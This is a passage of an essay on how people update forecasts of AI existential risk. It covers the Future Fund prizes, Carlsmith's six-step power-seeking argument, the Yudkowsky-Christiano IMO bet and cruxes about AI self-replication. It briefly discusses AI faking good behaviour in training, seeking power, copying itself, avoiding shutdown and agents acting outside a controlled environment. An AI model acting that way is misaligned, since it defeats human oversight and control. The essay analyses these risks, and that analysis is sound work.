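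Suppose he had started out 70% sure that experts had strong objections. If they did, there was an 80% chance that a widely discussed book would make a convincing one public. If they didn't, there was still a 10% chance that he would find some criticism convincing. Finding none should then lower his 70% to 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.27) = 34%. He could make this kind of inference without judging the technical arguments from scratch, though he still had to judge the criticisms. His judgement may also have shifted because he was becoming friendlier towards the community that had introduced him to the subject.

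He also learned about the technology. *Reinforcement learning*, which trains a system by rewarding successful behaviour, made agents look easier to build than tools. His idea of a safe tool had relied on people being able to see how an AI reaches its answers, which became harder with modern systems.

This is only partly a success for debate, because Karnofsky attributes the change mainly to new observations. He had talked with the institute's supporters for years, and he says he understood their basic logic and considered whether he was just being stubborn. Those discussions had also failed to make his position clear to the other side. *Conversation on existential risk* (Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, 2014) records a later discussion, which Muehlhauser began by admitting that his last guess about Karnofsky's views had been wrong.

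The earlier arguments did help him in one way, by leading him to name the objection he thought the experts held, so he could notice when none of them raised it. If he had said only that the institute seemed odd, the reception of a book could hardly have proved him wrong. He still wrote that he wasn't certain he had been right to change his mind.

### Paying critics to find mistakes

In September 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropy financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered large prizes to anyone who could change its mind about AI. It said better answers could affect how it spent hundreds of millions of dollars. It also wanted to test the claim that experts could easily explain what was wrong with speculation about AI if someone gave them a reason to bother.

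The fund published its probabilities and the new probabilities that would trigger payment. It used "AGI" to mean AI that could transform the economy about as much as cheap substitutes for all human workers would.

| Claim | Fund's estimate | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, loss of control causes extinction or drastically curtails humanity's potential | 15% | 7% or 35% | Below 3% or above 75% |
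| AGI arrives by 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by 2100 | 60% | 30% | No prize |

Moving the first estimate from 15% to 7% would require an argument with a likelihood ratio of about 2.3 against the claim, and moving it to 35% would require one of about 3 in its favour. The top prizes would require ratios of nearly 6 against and 17 in favour. These thresholds were demanding but not absurd. A critic who showed that one of the fund's main assumptions was twice as likely to be false as the fund thought might have come close to the smaller prize.

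The fund also offered $200,000 for the best critique of any of its positions, even if its estimate didn't change, and it named Karnofsky's 2012 post among past works that might have qualified. It admitted that critics could reasonably doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI would acknowledge a mistake, so a panel of superforecasters could recommend smaller prizes for entries that the fund had wrongly passed over. But the fund didn't promise to read every entry. It would rely partly on people it trusted to pick out the ones that deserved attention, so a critic those people didn't know might have had trouble getting the fund to consider an entry.

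The experiment never finished, for reasons unrelated to the quality of the entries. FTX filed for bankruptcy, the fund's staff resigned, and Nick Beckstead, who had led the competition and supplied its probabilities, wrote that payment seemed very unlikely.

Open Philanthropy (2023) ran a smaller successor, the AI Worldviews Contest, partly to get people to publish work they had started for the first competition. Entrants could write about when AGI would arrive or how likely it was to cause a catastrophe. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, reported 135 submissions. Six won prizes totaling $225,000, and the Forecasting Research Institute received a separate $75,000 for its 2022 tournament.

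The winning entries mostly argued for less worry or longer timelines. Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow won one of the two first prizes with an argument based on interest rates. People who expect either extinction or enormous wealth soon have less reason to save, so real interest rates should be high if investors expect advanced AI soon. Rates were low, which suggested that investors did not expect it. Quintin Pope won the other first prize by arguing that human evolution provides no evidence that an AI system's abilities will suddenly outpace its good behaviour. Of the other winners, David Wheaton argued that AI systems are unlikely by default to fake good behaviour during training, and Michael Cohen argued that AI trained to imitate people is probably safe.

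Chris Leong, a reader, asked how much less worried Open Philanthropy was as a result. Schukraft replied that its staff had varied opinions and that the winning entries had not moved the judges' views "a ton". The judges had been looking for the best challenges to their own view, so he was not surprised that the winners leaned one way.

The judges may have been right to move so little, if they already knew the main points or found the essays clever but wrong. Or they may have been reluctant to change a view that guided their grants. Readers can't tell which, because Open Philanthropy did not publish the judges' probabilities before and after they read the entries. The Future Fund had published its starting probabilities, so anyone could have seen whether a prize-winning argument changed them.

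### Carlsmith's reviewers

Beckstead said his 15% figure was partly influenced by Joseph Carlsmith, whose 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, broke the danger into six steps. Carlsmith estimated the probability of each step by 2070, assuming the earlier ones had occurred.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans and acts strategically with advanced abilities | 65% |
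| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| Building a safe version is much harder than building an attractive but unsafe one | 40% |
| Some of the unsafe systems seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% |
| This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

These come to about 5% when multiplied together. Listing them separately helps critics identify exactly where an estimate is wrong, and Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers to do so. The reviewers' totals ranged from 0.00002%, from the philosopher David Thorstad, to more than 77%, from Soares, and most were below 10%.

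Disagreements that look moderate at each step can produce a range this wide. Giving every step 95% yields 74% overall, while giving every step 20% yields 0.006%. The reviews therefore showed where people differed but not who was mistaken. Beckstead found them helpful to varying degrees but said none would have won a large prize.

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. He gave no reason in the note, so the change is not evidence that a reviewer had found an error. Most of his reviewers' estimates were below his original 5% or not far above it, so he had not simply moved towards the majority. Later, superforecasters recruited by the company Good Judgment studied the same steps closely and rejected much of the argument. Their median estimate of a catastrophe by 2070 was about 1%.

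Carlsmith returned to the subject in his 2023 essay *Predictable Updating About AI Risk*. He applied the rule that people shouldn't be able to predict which way their minds will change to those who expect to become more worried once they see powerful AI. They can find their error without a critic by comparing how worried they expect to become with their current estimates of the risk.

Beckstead thought Carlsmith's total was "perhaps somewhat low". If the first step happens, Carlsmith's original numbers give a risk of 5.1% / 0.65, or about 8%, roughly half of Beckstead's 15%. The two used different definitions of advanced AI, so the comparison is loose. Still, persuading Beckstead to adopt the numbers in a report he already admired would have brought his estimate close to the 7% that triggered a $500,000 prize.

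### Predictions that events have settled

Nobody can yet score an estimate of catastrophe by 2070 or 2100, so some people have tried to turn their disagreements into predictions that can be checked sooner. The best-known example is a bet between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Both took the danger seriously but disagreed about whether AI would improve smoothly or in sudden jumps. Christiano gave AI an 8% chance of winning a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%.

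In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI announced gold-medal-level scores. Yudkowsky had thought this about twice as likely as Christiano had, so an onlooker who had trusted the two men equally should now favour Yudkowsky's view of progress by about 2 to 1. Both men had expected AI to fail, so a failure would have favoured Christiano only slightly, by 92 to 84.

The written numbers matter because, without them, both men could have misremembered themselves as having expected the medal. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that many experts later claimed to have given higher probabilities to what happened than they really had.

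Participants in the 2022 tournament had also forecast the medal, with the typical superforecaster expecting it in 2035 and the typical expert in 2030. When the Forecasting Research Institute scored the tournament's short-range forecasts in 2025, it reported that superforecasters had given a medal by 2025 a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Both groups had underestimated AI, superforecasters more than experts. On four questions about AI performance, including this one, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of about 10%, compared with about 25% for experts.

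But the questions covered much more than AI, and neither group was clearly more accurate over the full set. People with better short-range scores also did not tend to give particularly high or low estimates of long-range risk. The four AI questions are weaker evidence than four independent tests would be, because the same rapid improvement in language models probably explains most of the surprises.

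Months of discussion had not corrected this mistake. Superforecasters in the tournament had the chance to hear from people who expected faster progress, but most still thought the medal would take more than a decade, and it took three years. Questioning may not expose an error when hardly anyone in the conversation expects the right answer.

### Why an error about speed doesn't settle the risk

Sceptics who underestimated AI's progress have not necessarily underestimated its danger. The median sceptic in the 2023 collaboration already gave a 90% chance of AI surpassing people by 2100 but only a 0.12% chance of catastrophe. If a catastrophe requires such AI, becoming certain that it will arrive would raise the sceptic's estimate only to 0.13% (0.12% / 0.9 ≈ 0.13%).

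An earlier arrival could matter more than that, because it leaves more years in which something could go wrong. Suppose a sceptic had expected such AI in 2080 and now expects it in 2035. If the yearly risk is constant after it arrives, the period of risk before 2100 grows from 20 years to 65, and the total risk over that period rises from 0.12% to about 0.39%. That is still far below the concerned group's 20%. Most of the gap comes from disagreement about what powerful AI would do and whether people could stop it.

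Faster progress could also leave less time to make AI safe, which would raise the yearly risk. A wrong forecast can also discredit the method behind it. If someone expected the gold medal to come late because she assumes the world changes slowly, and thinks extinction is improbable for the same reason, an early medal should weaken both conclusions. A sceptic who thinks extinction is improbable because it would be physically difficult has less reason to change her estimate.

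Advocates should be judged the same way when they are wrong about how fast AI will advance. If AI surpasses people ten years later than an advocate predicted, it may still be just as hard to control, but the next date she predicts will deserve less trust.

More scored forecasts would help. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models largely drafted under human direction, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write that the field lacks settled forecasts for checking anyone's accuracy. They add that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. Settling a bet about the speed of AI progress will not remove that kind of disagreement.

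### Common ground between rival forecasts

In November 2025, the magazine *Asterisk* published a joint statement in which people on both sides of the dispute about speed tried to set out what they agreed on. One group had written *AI 2027*, the forecast that Pinker later attacked. The other was the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who had argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will spread through the economy gradually, as electricity and the internet did, and that people can stay in control of it.

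Narayanan and Kapoor granted that "strong AGI" would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it in the near future. The *AI 2027* team granted that AI would be a normal technology until strong AGI arrived, and that this might not happen this decade. Both sides agreed that nobody has solved the alignment problem, that AI should not control critical systems, that governments should be able to track what AI companies are doing, and that secret, rapid improvement of AI by AI would be bad.

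The two sides still disagreed about how soon strong AGI is likely to arrive and how quickly AI could transform society. Neither had to give up its forecast to sign. Narayanan and Kapoor could readily grant what would follow from an early arrival because they thought it improbable. Readers of the two original works might have thought that one side considered alignment solved or that the other was certain of its dates, and the statement corrected those impressions. It is weaker evidence that either side found a mistake in its own view.

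The agreement on policy resembles what several sceptics told Rosenberg and colleagues during the 2023 collaboration. One called a 1% risk high. Another wrote that governments should respond to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying in the same way as to a 25% chance. If that is right, the two sides would not need to settle even a large and lasting disagreement about the probability before they act.

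### The cruxes of 2023, three years later

The collaboration's best crux was whether METR or a similar group will find by the end of 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. That question is still open. In August 2025, METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5 and judged it unlikely to cause a catastrophe by escaping and copying itself. AI agents did act outside a controlled environment in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which is part of what the question covers. But agents can break into a company's systems without being able to support themselves or survive a shutdown attempt. No evaluator appears to have reported an AI with all the abilities in the question.

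The sceptics can revise their estimates before 2030. Suppose one of them had an estimate of 0.1% in 2023, gave the finding a 5% chance and said it would raise his estimate to 1%. To be consistent, he must also expect to lower his estimate to about 0.05% if the finding never comes. If the events of 2026 have persuaded him that the finding now has a 50% chance, his estimate should already be about 0.5%, five times what it was. If he thinks the attack is weak evidence about whether AI can copy itself and resist shutdown, he can reasonably stay near 0.1%.

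Three years of rapid progress without the full finding should reassure the concerned participants a little, but the attack is a reason for more concern. It bears more directly on the sceptics' doubts, because their strongest cruxes tended to concern lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power harmfully. Many of the concerned participants' strongest cruxes were about progress in alignment research, which a security breach does little to settle.

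The Forecasting Research Institute does not appear to have published new answers from the 22 participants, although Rosenberg and colleagues described the project as ongoing and invited readers to suggest better cruxes. A second survey could ask whether each participant now thinks the METR finding is more likely, and whether their estimate of catastrophe has changed as much as their 2023 answers imply. Any participant, sceptical or concerned, who has changed their mind about the finding but not about the risk would have to explain why the crux no longer matters.
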